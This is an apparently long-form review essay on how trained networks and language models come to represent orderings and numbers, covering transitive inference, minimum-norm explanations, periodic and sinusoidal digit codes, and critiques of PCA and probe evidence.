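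## Why learning from comparisons can put items on a line

The linear view describes where a model puts ordered items but doesn't explain why training would put them there. A network could instead store each comparison as a separate fact. One explanation for why it might not comes from a simple task that psychologists call transitive inference. The learner is shown only comparisons between neighbours, such as A < B and B < C, and must work out that A < C. Researchers can train a small network on this task from scratch, so they know exactly which comparisons were in its training data.

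### Distance effects and end items

Piaget believed that children cannot make such inferences before about the age of seven. Bryant and Trabasso suspected that younger children fail because they forget the premises. As *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* recounts, they trained children thoroughly on rods of different lengths, using the pairs A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E. With only three rods, A would always be the taller and C always the shorter, so a child could answer "A or C?" without any inference. Five rods allow a test with B and D, which the children had never compared and which had each been the taller rod in one pair and the shorter in another.

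Researchers have repeatedly found that people and animals are more accurate on pairs whose items lie far apart in the order (the symbolic distance effect) and on pairs that include the first or last item (the terminal-item effect). Singh takes the distance effect as the characteristic sign of a mental number line, because distant positions on a line are hard to confuse. Someone who instead chained the premises together would need more steps for distant pairs and should do worse on them.

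However, knowing the end items is enough to produce a distance effect. Suppose a learner of seven items, A to G, knows only that A always comes first and G always comes last, and guesses whenever a pair contains neither. On average, it will be right on 70% of pairs two places apart, 75% of those three apart, 83% of those four apart and all pairs further apart than that. Its accuracy rises with distance although it does not know the order of B to F. A distance effect is therefore good evidence for a line only if it also appears among these interior items.

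### One score per item

A linear model is enough to produce both the transitive inference and the distance effect. If each pair is represented by a vector with −1 for the first item, +1 for the second and 0 for all the others, the model has one weight per item, and its output is the second item's weight minus the first's. If training makes the output 1 for A–B and 1 for B–C, the output for A–C has to be 2. Training never included A–C, but the model orders that pair correctly and by a larger margin than the pairs it was trained on.

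*Transitive reasoning as linear classification* (2026) reports the same behaviour in a linear classifier with no built-in assumption about order or transitivity. The classifier produces an ordered set of ranks when applied to single items, and the difference between two items' ranks determines its choice between them.

In this example, the model's weights encode the order, but the items' vectors do not. Each item has its own coordinate, so all the vectors are equally far apart and PCA would find no preferred direction among them. For a number line to appear in the embeddings, the network has to change the embeddings during training or compute new ones in its later layers.

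### A transformer trained only on neighbours

Singh tested this with a one-layer transformer of about 50,000 parameters, whose embeddings change during training. The items were 10, 15 or 20 meaningless tokens in a hidden order. Given two of them, the network had to output which came first. With 15 items there are 210 ordered pairs. The network trained on the 28 pairs whose items are adjacent in that order and was tested on the other 182.

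The network got the training pairs right almost immediately. Its accuracy on distant pairs rose later, along with the share of the embeddings' variance explained by PC1. The 15 items' positions on PC1 were essentially random at the start of training, but at the best point their correlation with rank was 0.96.

The network's confidence also rose with the difference in rank between the two items. Singh measured confidence as the gap between the scores the network gave the right and wrong answers just before choosing. Items further apart in rank were also further apart along PC1, but this adds little, because it must be true on average of any items that are in order along a line. Confidence is more informative because it comes from the network's output.

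The line faded as training continued with the same weight decay, and both the accuracy on distant pairs and the variance on PC1 fell again. Singh therefore tried several strengths of weight decay for each number of items and took all measurements at the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on distant pairs. The correlation of 0.96 thus describes the network at its most accurate checkpoint, not at the end of training. If the network needs the line to compare distant items, choosing the most accurate checkpoint also favours the one with the best line. A fairer estimate would use some of the distant pairs to choose the checkpoint and the rest to test it.

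The network learned the neighbouring pairs some time before it generalised to distant ones, so at first it must have been doing something other than comparing one score per item, such as memorising the pairs. If it had compared scores from the start, getting every neighbouring pair right would have put all the scores in order, and every distant comparison would have been right at the same time.

### The minimum-norm argument

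Singh explains the line by weight decay, which shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at each training step. Among solutions that fit the training data, weight decay favours those with a small norm, meaning a small sum of squared weights. In a simplified version of the network, each of N items has an embedding hᵢ, and a fixed direction w of length 1 turns it into a score sᵢ = w·hᵢ. The network puts item j after item i if sⱼ > sᵢ. Training on neighbours requires

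sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ

for some fixed margin γ > 0, and weight decay makes Σ|hᵢ|² as small as possible.

Each embedding is the sum of a part along w and a part perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras, |hᵢ|² is sᵢ² plus the squared length of the perpendicular part. That part increases the norm without affecting the score, so at the minimum it is zero and every embedding lies on the line through w.

It remains to choose the scores that minimise Σsᵢ². For any N numbers,

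N·Σsᵢ² = (Σsᵢ)² + Σ(sⱼ − sᵢ)²,

where the last sum runs over all pairs with i < j. Items i and j are separated by j − i gaps of at least γ, so sⱼ − sᵢ is at least (j − i)γ. The last sum is therefore smallest when every gap equals γ exactly, and the first term is smallest when the scores are centred on zero. Both are possible at once, so the best scores are equally spaced around zero, with

Σsᵢ² = γ²N(N² − 1)/12.

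For five items and γ = 1, the scores are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and their squares sum to 10. Singh reaches the same result by sliding two blocks of scores towards each other, but mistakenly writes in the proof that this widens the gap between them.

The proof is sound, but its result depends more on the assumptions than on weight decay. The margins alone force the scores to rise from the first item to the last, whatever the norm. The embeddings collapse onto one line because the simplified network uses only their scores. Training w along with the embeddings would not change this, since the shortest embedding with a given score is always a multiple of w. The key assumption is that the network compares one linear score per item, which the real network evidently did not do at first.

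Singh reports that networks trained without weight decay never arranged their embeddings in a line, and treats this as confirmation. In the simplified network, though, removing weight decay would leave the scores in order and only allow the embeddings to spread out sideways. If weight decay helped the real network to generalise, it probably did so by discouraging memorisation of pairs, which the proof doesn't cover. The later loss of the line is also hard to explain on this account. If the line were the full network's minimum-norm solution, further training with weight decay should tend to preserve it. Singh says the argument concerns the optimum, not the course of training.

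### Why the end items stand apart

In the network with 15 items, the middle items bunched together on PC1, and the first and last lay further out than equal spacing would put them. Singh argues that the minimum-norm solution predicts this, because an end item has a neighbour on only one side and can move outward with less increase in the norm. But the proof already covers end items with only one neighbour, and it gives equal gaps. With five items, for example, moving the end scores from ±2 to ±2.5 still satisfies every margin but raises the sum of squares from 10 to 14.5.

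A better explanation comes from a theory by Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, which Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, restate and extend. It covers networks with fixed features of a pair and a trained linear readout. The output for items j and k is

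rⱼ − rₖ + tⱼₖ,

where r is a rank for each item and t is a memorised correction for one particular pair. The correction is zero for pairs outside the training data. Fitting the training pairs exactly with the smallest norm means minimising

2/(1 − α) · Σrⱼ² + 1/α · Σtⱼₖ²,

where each pair counts once. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the features mix the two items together. At α = 0 the network can only use ranks, and at α = 1 it is a lookup table. Cheng and Lippl give about 0.15 for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the most common kind of artificial neuron.

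Now the gaps between ranks no longer need to reach a fixed margin, because the memorised corrections can make up the difference. If the ranks start at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, widening an outer gap by a small amount ε moves only the end item and raises the sum of squares by about 4ε. Widening the next gap by ε while keeping the outer one the same moves two items and raises the sum by about 6ε. Keeping the outer gaps wide and relying more on memorised corrections in the middle therefore adds less to the sum of squares than doing the reverse.

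For five items, the algebra gives outer gaps that are 1 + 2α/(1 − α) times as wide as the inner ones, or 1.35 times as wide at α = 0.15. The outputs in favour of the right answer are as follows.

| Pair | Places apart | In the training data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two neighbours | 1 | Yes | 1.00 |
| B–D | 2 | No | 0.92 |
| A–C, C–E | 2 | No | 1.08 |
| A–D, B–E | 3 | No | 1.54 |
| A–E | 4 | No | 2.16 |

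The untrained pairs show both classic effects. The output grows with distance, and among pairs two places apart, it is larger for those with an end item than for B–D. Training pairs also do slightly better than B–D, a pattern that some studies of people have found.

The same reasoning applies to Singh's transformer, which was trained with cross-entropy, a loss that penalises small margins but still allows them. When the gaps can vary, the items at the ends can move outward more easily, but this contradicts the proposition meant to explain it.

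Cheng and Lippl also tested the theory on pretrained language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the models further to predict which of two sports teams, some with invented names, was likely to win, and to compare pairs of poker hands. The models generalised to pairs they had not seen, and they did worst on items from the middle of the order.

### Orders in the weights and orders in the prompt

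An order can also appear for the first time in a language model's prompt. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares this with learning an order during training, using a two-layer transformer and seven images of written characters. For in-weights learning, the seven images kept the same order throughout training, and the rest of the input was irrelevant. For in-context learning, each input contained a new order, given as labelled pairs of neighbours, and the network had to answer a question about one of those pairs.

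The in-weights network generalised to distant pairs and showed both the distance effect and the terminal-item effect. The in-context network answered the pairs in its input correctly but did not generalise. It did better than chance on distant pairs only when they included an end item, which it could recognise because that item appeared with only one other. Its attention heads had learned to find the matching pair in the input and copy its label. When all heads were switched off except one essential head and one other, accuracy was higher the more the other head attended to the matching label, which confirmed that the network depended on this copying.

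Geerts and colleagues ran PCA on the final-layer vectors for all pairs of items, so each point in their plots represents a pair, not a single item.

| Training | Variance on PC1 | Order of the pairs on PC1 | Distant interior pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-weights | About 41% | By signed distance, from −6 to +6 | Yes |
| In-context | About 73% | Separates the trained pairs only | No |
| In-context, after linear regression | About 72% | By signed distance | Yes |

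The two in-context networks have almost the same variance fraction, but only one of them orders the pairs. The in-weights network also orders them, with a much lower fraction. The ordered plots are weaker evidence that single items lie on a line than they seem, because the network computes its answer directly from the final layer. If it answers more strongly for distant pairs, the vectors in that layer must vary with distance, whether or not single items lie on a line in earlier layers.

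In the third condition, the researchers first trained the network to solve linear regression problems given in its input, then tested it on transitive inference without further training. The network generalised and showed both effects, and the match-and-copy heads did not form. An in-context network can also learn to generalise directly if its training includes distant pairs, but then it shows no distance effect. The network therefore copies because of how it was trained, not because it is unable to generalise. If the answer to every training question is in the input, the network does not need to work out ranks.

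Geerts and colleagues also asked seven large language models to imagine the items in a problem on a number line or on a circle. The number line gave better results in all but the smallest model, mainly when the order in the problem conflicted with real-world knowledge. Since a circle is a misleading picture of a ranking, this comparison doesn't show that the models have a number line inside them.

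Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* that people and networks have two ways to solve the task. With the geometric method, the learner compares ranks it has already built up, which is quick and works best for items that are far apart in the order. With the algebraic method, the learner goes through the premises one at a time, so items that are farther apart take more steps and leave more chances for error. The algebraic method should therefore reverse the distance effect.

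They found that transformers and 40 human participants did better on distant items when the order was familiar, and worse when the items were new and the premises were visible. Of 18 large language models, 15 also did better on distant items when asked about real quantities, such as the populations of countries, and worse when asked about unfamiliar people whose heights the prompt compared. The end items can't explain the reversal, because the prompts listed items beyond both ends of the range that the questions covered. They may still have contributed to the ordinary distance effect in the small transformers, because the first and last of the seven items in the learned order each always had the same answer during training.

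Russin and colleagues went further than PCA by changing the networks' vectors. In transformers trained so that one order was much more frequent than the others, they erased from every layer the direction that encoded an item's rank in that order. Accuracy from memory fell substantially, while accuracy after step-by-step reasoning stayed largely the same. Disabling two attention heads that read the premises had the opposite effect. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-32B, a large language model, when they erased its rank direction or disabled 32 of its 4,096 heads. These results are much better evidence than a high correlation on PC1 that a model relies on a learned order, though they don't show what the model calculates from the ranks.

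The two methods also seem to compete during learning. When the researchers disabled the premise-reading heads while a network was learning a fixed order, it was later better at comparing non-neighbouring items from memory. A network that can work out answers from its input has less need to store the order.

### When training produces something other than a line

Explicit weight decay does not seem to be necessary for an order to form. Russin and colleagues used none, and Geerts and colleagues used a negligible amount. This is possibly because ordinary gradient descent can favour small norms. In a linear model whose weights start at zero, it ends at the minimum-norm solution without any penalty. That result doesn't strictly apply to these experiments, which trained with Adam instead.

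A small norm does not always favour ranks. Lippl and colleagues proved that it leads networks with fixed, partly mixed features to generalise. But networks that substantially changed their internal features during training generalised poorly, even though such change is often an advantage. These networks also minimised a norm, but over their hidden weights, which produced a local code that was not transitive. Singh's claim that weight decay must favour the line is therefore too strong for networks in general.

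Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, studied a related task with several separate chains of symbols. Their analysis assumes that training maximises the smallest margin for a given norm, which is equivalent to minimising the norm for a given margin. They trained a one-layer transformer on pairs of symbols up to a certain distance apart and tested it on pairs further apart. With B chains, its accuracy on the distant pairs fell roughly as 1/B², because it fitted correlations that held only at the trained distances. Accuracy stayed high if the transformer first listed all the symbols in a chain.

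In that experiment, the network clearly failed to generalise under a minimum-norm principle, but this was not quite a failure to find an order. The wrong pairs always came from two different chains, so the network only had to recognise whether two symbols came from the same chain. Its input embeddings were also random and fixed, so no line could have formed in them.

Real comparisons often contain exceptions, such as a weak team that regularly beats a strong one. Cheng and Lippl added one to an order of nine items by putting the sixth above the fourth, although the fourth came above the fifth and the fifth above the sixth. No set of ranks can satisfy all three comparisons. With ranks alone, the best compromise gives these three items equal ranks. When the network can also memorise pairs, it usually ranks these three in reverse and the items on either side in the right order. A number line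 fitted to such ranks would look good overall but have the middle three items backwards.

The backward stretch can also cause errors in comparisons across the loop, such as the third item with the seventh. A stronger norm penalty lowers accuracy on these comparisons. When Cheng and Lippl retrained only the final layer of a language model, increasing the penalty eventually pushed accuracy on the third-versus-seventh comparison below chance.

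The range of orders in the training data also matters. Russin and colleagues trained transformers on 100 different orders of the same items and varied how often each order appeared. When all the orders were equally common, the networks learned to reason from the premises but were less accurate when answering from memory. When one order dominated, they memorised it and did worse on new ones. They did well at both when the most common order made up about 60% to 90% of the examples. This suggests looking for stored number lines among orders that stay the same across a model's training text, such as years and sizes, rather than those that change from one text to the next.

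*Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* found that networks can reach several different solutions even on the basic task, and that these solutions lead to different predictions about behaviour and neural activity. People who had to remember the first item until they saw the second did not behave like the networks with the most intuitive solution.

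Brains, too, have other codes for rank besides a line. *The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations* describes some neurons whose firing rate indicates an item's rank, and others that fire only for one rank and a few ranks next to it. The first kind can put items along a single dominant direction. In the second kind, different neurons are active at different ranks, so the items follow a curve through many dimensions. A weighted sum of the neurons' activity can still recover the items' order.

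## The view that the line is a projection of curves, waves and digit features

Many researchers think that language models, like some groups of neurons, arrange numbers along a curve rather than a straight line. On this view, an embedding combines several features of a number, such as its rough size, its last digit, whether it is even and how many digits it has, and the points for successive numbers wind through many dimensions. A probe or PC1 flattens this path onto one axis, much as a side view of a spiral staircase shows the height of each step but not which way it faces. If this view is right, a high rank correlation is correct but misses much of what the embedding encodes, and the spacing of the points depends on the axis chosen.

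### Compression and the length of a number

AlQuabeh and colleagues argue that language models compress large numbers, as some psychologists believe people do. Their evidence is the growth factor β. They projected the numbers, averaged the positions within each group to get one position xᵢ per power of ten, and chose α and β to minimise

Σ(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ − αβⁱ)².

The gaps then grow by a factor of β at each step, and β = 1 corresponds to a logarithmic scale.

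Larger numbers also have more digits, so a model that represented only the length of a string would still put numbers in roughly the right order. AlQuabeh and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with random letter strings that had the same lengths in tokens as the numbers. They gave each letter a random value and treated each string as a number in base 26, so longer strings counted as larger and the order among strings of equal length was arbitrary.

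| Model | ρ on PC1, numbers | ρ on PC1, letters | Variance on PC1, numbers | Variance on PC1, letters | ρ with PLS, numbers | ρ with PLS, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.45 | 60% | 24% | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 31% | 16% | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.11 | 32% | 21% | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 44% | 22% | 0.88 | 0.86 |
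| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.56 | 48% | 19% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.57 | 35% | 17% | 0.91 | 0.93 |

AlQuabeh and colleagues emphasise that PC1 accounts for more of the variance for numbers than for letters in every model. But the rank correlations in Mistral and Pythia are nearly as high for meaningless letter strings as for numbers, and with PLS, the correlations for letters equal or exceed those for numbers in three models. Only length could order the letter strings, apart from overfitting, which is possible with PLS because the study reports no held-out scores for it. In Llama-2 and GPT-2, the letters scored far lower on PC1, so a general sensitivity to string length can't explain the number line there, although a model could still encode the length of numbers in particular.

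The choice of numbers makes this hard to rule out. A projection that contained only the number of digits would also give β = 1, the value for a logarithmic number line, because the mean number of digits rises by one per group. The group around 1,000 runs from 981 to 1,020, so it has 19 three-digit numbers and 21 four-digit numbers, with a mean of 3.525 digits. For the group around 10,000, the mean is 4.525. The rank correlation would also be high, because ρ is insensitive to order within groups. For all the numbers from 1 to 20 and in the groups around 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the correlation between digit count and value is 0.97.

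The positions of 1,015, 9,985 and 10,015 would distinguish the two explanations. A code for the number of digits would put 9,985 in the same place as 1,015, whereas a code for size would put it next to 10,015.

AlQuabeh and colleagues also asked two models for people's birth years and the populations of cities and countries, and applied PLS to the vector at the question mark. The input contains no number whose length could reveal the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, ρ was 0.84 for birth years and 0.63 for populations. Most birth years have four digits, so answer length can't explain much of the birth-year result either. But in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, ρ was only 0.03 for birth years, even though the researchers had kept only correct answers.

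### Why PCA and PLS disagree about spacing

In Mistral, β was 14.87 with PLS but only 1.05 with PCA. AlQuabeh and colleagues trust PCA because it doesn't use the target values. An example with three invented points shows how much the two methods' results can differ.

| Number | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | −1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 |

PC1 is the first coordinate, with 57% of the variance. The numbers 1, 10 and 100 are equally spaced along it, so β = 1 and the scale is logarithmic. The PLS direction is proportional to (99, 40.5), and the second gap along it is 4.2 times the first, so the scale is partly compressed. A linear probe for the value computes 49.5 times the first coordinate plus 27 times the second plus 37. This gives exactly 1, 10 and 100, so β = 10 and the scale is not compressed at all. The three methods can give different spacings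 because the points lie on a bend. If the points lay on a straight line, every direction that separated them would give the same ratio of gaps.

Distances between embeddings are a better measure of compression because they don't depend on a choice of direction. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured them for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In the layers of Llama with the clearest pattern, the difference between two numbers' logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variance in the distances, while the difference between the numbers themselves explained 14% to 32%. The logarithmic fit was better than the linear one throughout the second half of both models. Cacioli concludes that the overall geometry is logarithmic, and that linear probes still succeed because the compression is smooth.

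Cacioli also analyzed the number of digits alongside logarithmic size. Logarithmic size explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distances, and the number of digits explained 8% to 15%. This is the best evidence here that the compression reflects more than the number of digits, though it comes from a preprint by a single independent researcher.

Strings can also be similar in ways other than length. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) reports that models mix numerical distance with edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one string into another. By edit distance, 1,000 is closer to 9,000 than to 999. Context reduced this mixing but did not remove it.

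### Numbers as readings on several clocks

Other researchers argue that the main structure is periodic. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) proposed that models store each digit separately, with the ten possible digits arranged in a circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circular representations of months and days of the week. A circle suits months because it places December next to January, while a line would put them at opposite ends.

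The simplest periodic code for a number works like a clock with ten hours. Each step from one number to the next turns the hand by 36 degrees, and the embedding stores the cosine and sine of its angle. The code gives the last digit exactly. But suppose that a researcher, unaware of the clock, fits a linear probe to predict the values of 0 to 9 from the cosine and sine:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
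|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of the hand | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° | 216° | 252° | 288° | 324° |
| Best linear prediction | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

The probe gives the same output for 0 and 4, and for 5 and 9, yet its R² on these ten digits is 0.63 and its ρ is 0.77. A researcher might therefore mistake a perfect circle for an imperfect number line. If the numbers run from 0 to 99 instead, the code goes around the circle ten times and R² falls below 0.01.

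One such clock can't distinguish 7 from 17, but a second one that takes 100 steps to go round can, because its hand is at 25 degrees for 7 and 61 degrees for 17. The fast clock gives precision and the slow one gives approximate size, like the minute and hour hands of an ordinary clock. A code made of many such waves with different periods is called sinusoidal.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe for this code. They applied it to the input embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, which have a single token for each of these numbers. For each candidate number i, the probe computes

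score(i) = (W_out s(i)) · (W_in x),

where x is the embedding, s(i) lists the values at i of a fixed set of sine and cosine waves, and W_in and W_out are fitted matrices. It then picks the number with the highest score. Because s(i) comes from a formula, the probe can recognise numbers that were missing from its training data.

They compared the sinusoidal probe with three others, which predicted the number's value directly, its logarithm or its binary digits. In twenty-fold cross-validation, the sinusoidal probe identified the exact number with nearly perfect accuracy in most models and consistently did better than the others. All the probes scored zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings. The binary probe also had two fitted matrices and chose among the same numbers, so its lower accuracy suggests that the waves matter, not only the probe's flexibility.

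Kadlčík and colleagues say that this contradicts earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, who had concluded that models encode numbers linearly. But a model can have both a good number line and a more precise code that the line doesn't capture. Exact accuracy is a severe test for a probe that predicts a value. The numbers 0 to 999 have a standard deviation of 289, so a probe with an R² of 0.99 typically misses by about 29. Its predictions would round to the right integer less than 2% of the time, but would still put the numbers in nearly the right order.

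The sinusoidal probe's scores are also linear functions of the embedding, and the only nonlinear step is choosing the highest score. Since a weighted sum can recover the wave features, the evidence for them supports the general linear view and contradicts only the narrower claim that the number's value is itself the main feature.

OLMo 2 32B did not fit the pattern. The sinusoidal probe did poorly on its embeddings, which showed little sign of waves, but the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Clear waves in the input embeddings are therefore not necessary for accurate arithmetic.

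*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to hidden layers and ordinary text, such as recipes and medical notes. It used a version of the probe that learns the period of each wave. This probe identified numbers it had not seen in training with more than 80% accuracy in nearly all layers, and the exceptions were mostly first and last layers. A probe fitted to one middle layer also worked on others.

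They also report that all eight models they compared shared the same 63 strongest frequencies. This perfect agreement is less striking because they chose 63 as the largest number for which it held. For random word pieces, the top 63 frequencies overlapped much less.

When trained on all but one of the days or months, the same probe placed the missing one correctly for six of the seven days and eleven of the twelve months in every model. Štefánik and colleagues take this as further evidence for circles. All the errors were on the first item, even when they reversed the list, so they suspect the probe fails at zero. But the result doesn't establish a circle, because the probe can fit a wave so slow that it only rises from January to December. A better test is whether December is closer to January than to June.

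### Peaks that a probe cannot use

Researchers often look for waves with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the embeddings repeat at each period as one counts up from zero. In many language models, the result has sharp peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that a peak at period 2 does not guarantee that the model distinguishes odd numbers from even ones.

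Their proof writes each number as n = r + mT, where T is the period, r is the remainder after dividing n by T and m is how many times T goes into n. It gives the number the embedding

e(n) = Ar + Bm.

The size of the peak at period T depends only on A. Take T = 2, A = 1 and the numbers 0 to 9. If B is 0.01, the even numbers lie close to 0 and the odd ones close to 1, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. If B is 1, the even numbers lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the odd ones at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The odd numbers still lie one unit higher on average, so the peak is just as high, but the best threshold now classifies only six of the ten correctly. With more numbers, accuracy approaches the 50% expected from guessing.

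Fu and colleagues state that a peak is still necessary, because without one all remainders have the same mean embedding and a linear probe can do no better than chance. This half of their theorem holds for a probe fitted by logistic regression, the kind they use, because no direction improves the fit when the means are equal. It does not hold for every linear probe. Suppose that the embeddings of three even numbers are 0, 0 and 3, and those of three odd numbers are all 1. The means are equal and there is no peak, but a threshold of 0.5 classifies five of the six numbers correctly.

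They then trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text. All the networks had peaks at the same periods. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification, measured how well a linear probe could recover the remainders. For remainders after division by 10, a transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network, scored 78. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had a larger peak at period 10 than the transformer but scored no better than chance.

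The difference lies in how much the embeddings vary among numbers that share a remainder. The best direction v for telling remainders apart maximises

vᵀS_B v / vᵀS_W v,

where S_B measures the spread between the mean embeddings of the different remainders and S_W measures the spread within each remainder. In the LSTM, the periodic differences lay along directions in which numbers with the same remainder also varied a great deal. Its highest ratio was about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's.

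A Fourier plot is therefore weak evidence for a usable periodic code. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same peaks. The sinusoidal probes are better evidence because they were tested on identifying numbers that were not used to fit them. Fu and colleagues also found that linear probes recovered remainders almost perfectly in pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

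### Brackets, indentation and tables

If embeddings combine many features, the share that lies along a line should vary from one ordinal variable to another. Following earlier work on how a model counts characters, Bassi and Tomar found large differences between variables within the same three models. The variables included bracket depth, order of magnitude, the indentation of Python code, and the row and column of cells in simple text tables.

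| Variable | Best held-out score in each model | Variance among centroids |
|---|---|---|
| Table column | Accuracy 0.98 to 1.00 | More than 90% on PC1 |
| Bracket depth | Accuracy 0.53 to 0.57 | More than 90% on PC1 |
| Indentation | Accuracy about 0.94 | About half on PC1 in the two Gemma models |
| Table row | Accuracy 0.75 to 0.82 | One to four components needed for 90% |
| Order of magnitude | R² 0.54 to 0.69 | 40% to 62% on PC1 |

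The variance fraction is a poor predictor of probe accuracy. Indentation was easy to decode although its centroids did not lie on a line. Bracket depth was hard to decode even with nearly collinear centroids. The bracket depth probe was at least 99% accurate on its training tokens, so it overfitted badly. It may also have done poorly because it had to classify individual brackets, not their centroids.

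Bassi and Tomar suggest that a clean line forms when the model can compute the variable from the token itself, and that variables which depend on more of the text need more dimensions. This explanation is doubtful for their main example, bracket depth, because a closing bracket looks the same at depth 2 as at depth 9, and its depth depends on all the brackets before it. In the input table, the centroids for different depths can differ only because some tokens are more common at some depths, which would also explain why the probe did not generalise.

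In the middle layers of the third model, Qwen3-4B, PC1's share of the variance jumped to nearly 100% for both indentation and table rows. Bassi and Tomar describe this as a collapse to one dimension. As with bracket depth, a single outlying centroid could produce the same result.

They also replaced each token's projection on the first three principal components of the centroids with that of a token with a different label. In Gemma-2-2B, this lowered the probe's accuracy on indentation from 0.93 to 0.43, whereas replacing the projection on three random directions made almost no difference. For order of magnitude, R² fell by between 8 and 22, which is possible because R² has no lower limit.

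This experiment measured only the probe's accuracy. The three components are by construction the directions along which the centroids differ most, and the replacement values come from a token with another label, so a probe that uses these directions is bound to make mistakes. The result shows where the information is concentrated, as Bassi and Tomar say, but not whether the model would indent its next line differently.

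### Numbers with many decimal places

The way a number is written can also change the result. In *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, Davies, Nzoyem and colleagues (2025) tested seven commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage that convert text into a single embedding, using random numbers between 0 and 1 with one to twenty decimal places. A linear probe always reached an R² of at least 0.95, but PC1 held between 3% and 36% of the variance.

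For six of the seven models, R² fell from 1.00 to between 0.95 and 0.97 as the number of decimal places grew. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, an R² of 0.95 means a typical error of 0.065, so the probe can't reliably recover the first decimal place. The score of 1.00 is also less impressive than it looks, because numbers with one decimal place have only eleven possible values. Unless the samples of up to 500 numbers excluded repeats, the test values also appeared in the probe's training data. Recovery was less reliable for positive and negative whole numbers of up to twenty digits, where the lowest R² for Google's model was 0.48.

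Davies and colleagues reason that a one-dimensional quantity should produce one-dimensional embeddings, and regard the remaining variance as noise. Their title's claim about continuity doesn't follow from this, because points spread evenly around a circle change as smoothly as points on a line, but PC1 holds only half their variance. The remaining variance may also be useful. Most of the digits in a number with twenty decimal places barely affect its size, but a model needs them to copy the number or to tell it from a similar one.

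### What a comparison needs

A model can still use a line. To decide which of two numbers is larger, it needs their order but not a separate representation of their last digits. If an embedding contains both a coordinate for size and a circle that encodes the last digit, a weighted sum can extract the size and ignore the circle, no matter how much of the variance the circle accounts for. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe in models doing addition combines a straight component with circles in this way. For a different task, such as deciding whether a number is even, a model could use the circle and ignore the size.

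Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, looked for such differences between tasks by putting the numbers 1 to 9 into sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, order and parity, and comparing the embeddings of the same numbers in four models. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main components for one task usually accounted for less than 20% of the variance in another, so the numbers varied along largely different directions. But the numbers kept much the same arrangement relative to each other. After rotation and rescaling, the average mismatch between tasks was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when the researchers shuffled the numbers. A model may therefore have a similar number line in each task but in a different direction, in which case a probe fitted to one kind of prompt could fail on another.

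Hu and colleagues also found that the odd–even direction was at 88.8 degrees to the size direction, and the prime–composite direction at 68.8 degrees. They infer that the model keeps parity separate from size. The choice of numbers favours this result, because the odd and even numbers from 1 to 9 both average 5. Even if the embeddings were evenly spaced on a single straight line, the two groups would have the same mean position along it. The primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75, so the prime–composite direction would be expected to tilt somewhat towards size.

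*Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, a later study by Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, including AlQuabeh, measured β on PC1 in nine models and found that those with less compressed number lines were better at comparing numbers. We would expect this if the models compare positions along the line, since compression brings large numbers closer together. But this is a correlation across only nine models, and a generally better model might have both a less compressed line and more accurate answers.

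Cacioli's experiment is more direct. He shifted the embeddings along a direction fitted to the logarithm of the number while a model judged which of two quantities was larger, for example "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". In layer 5 of Llama, this changed the probability of the answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as shifts along random directions. In layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random direction. With 26 numbers and 4,096 coordinates, many directions fit the logarithm perfectly, so he may not have found the one that the later layers use. But if the result holds, the comparison depends more on the number line in layer 5 than in layer 23, even though the line is clearer in layer 23.

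## The view that word statistics already supply the order

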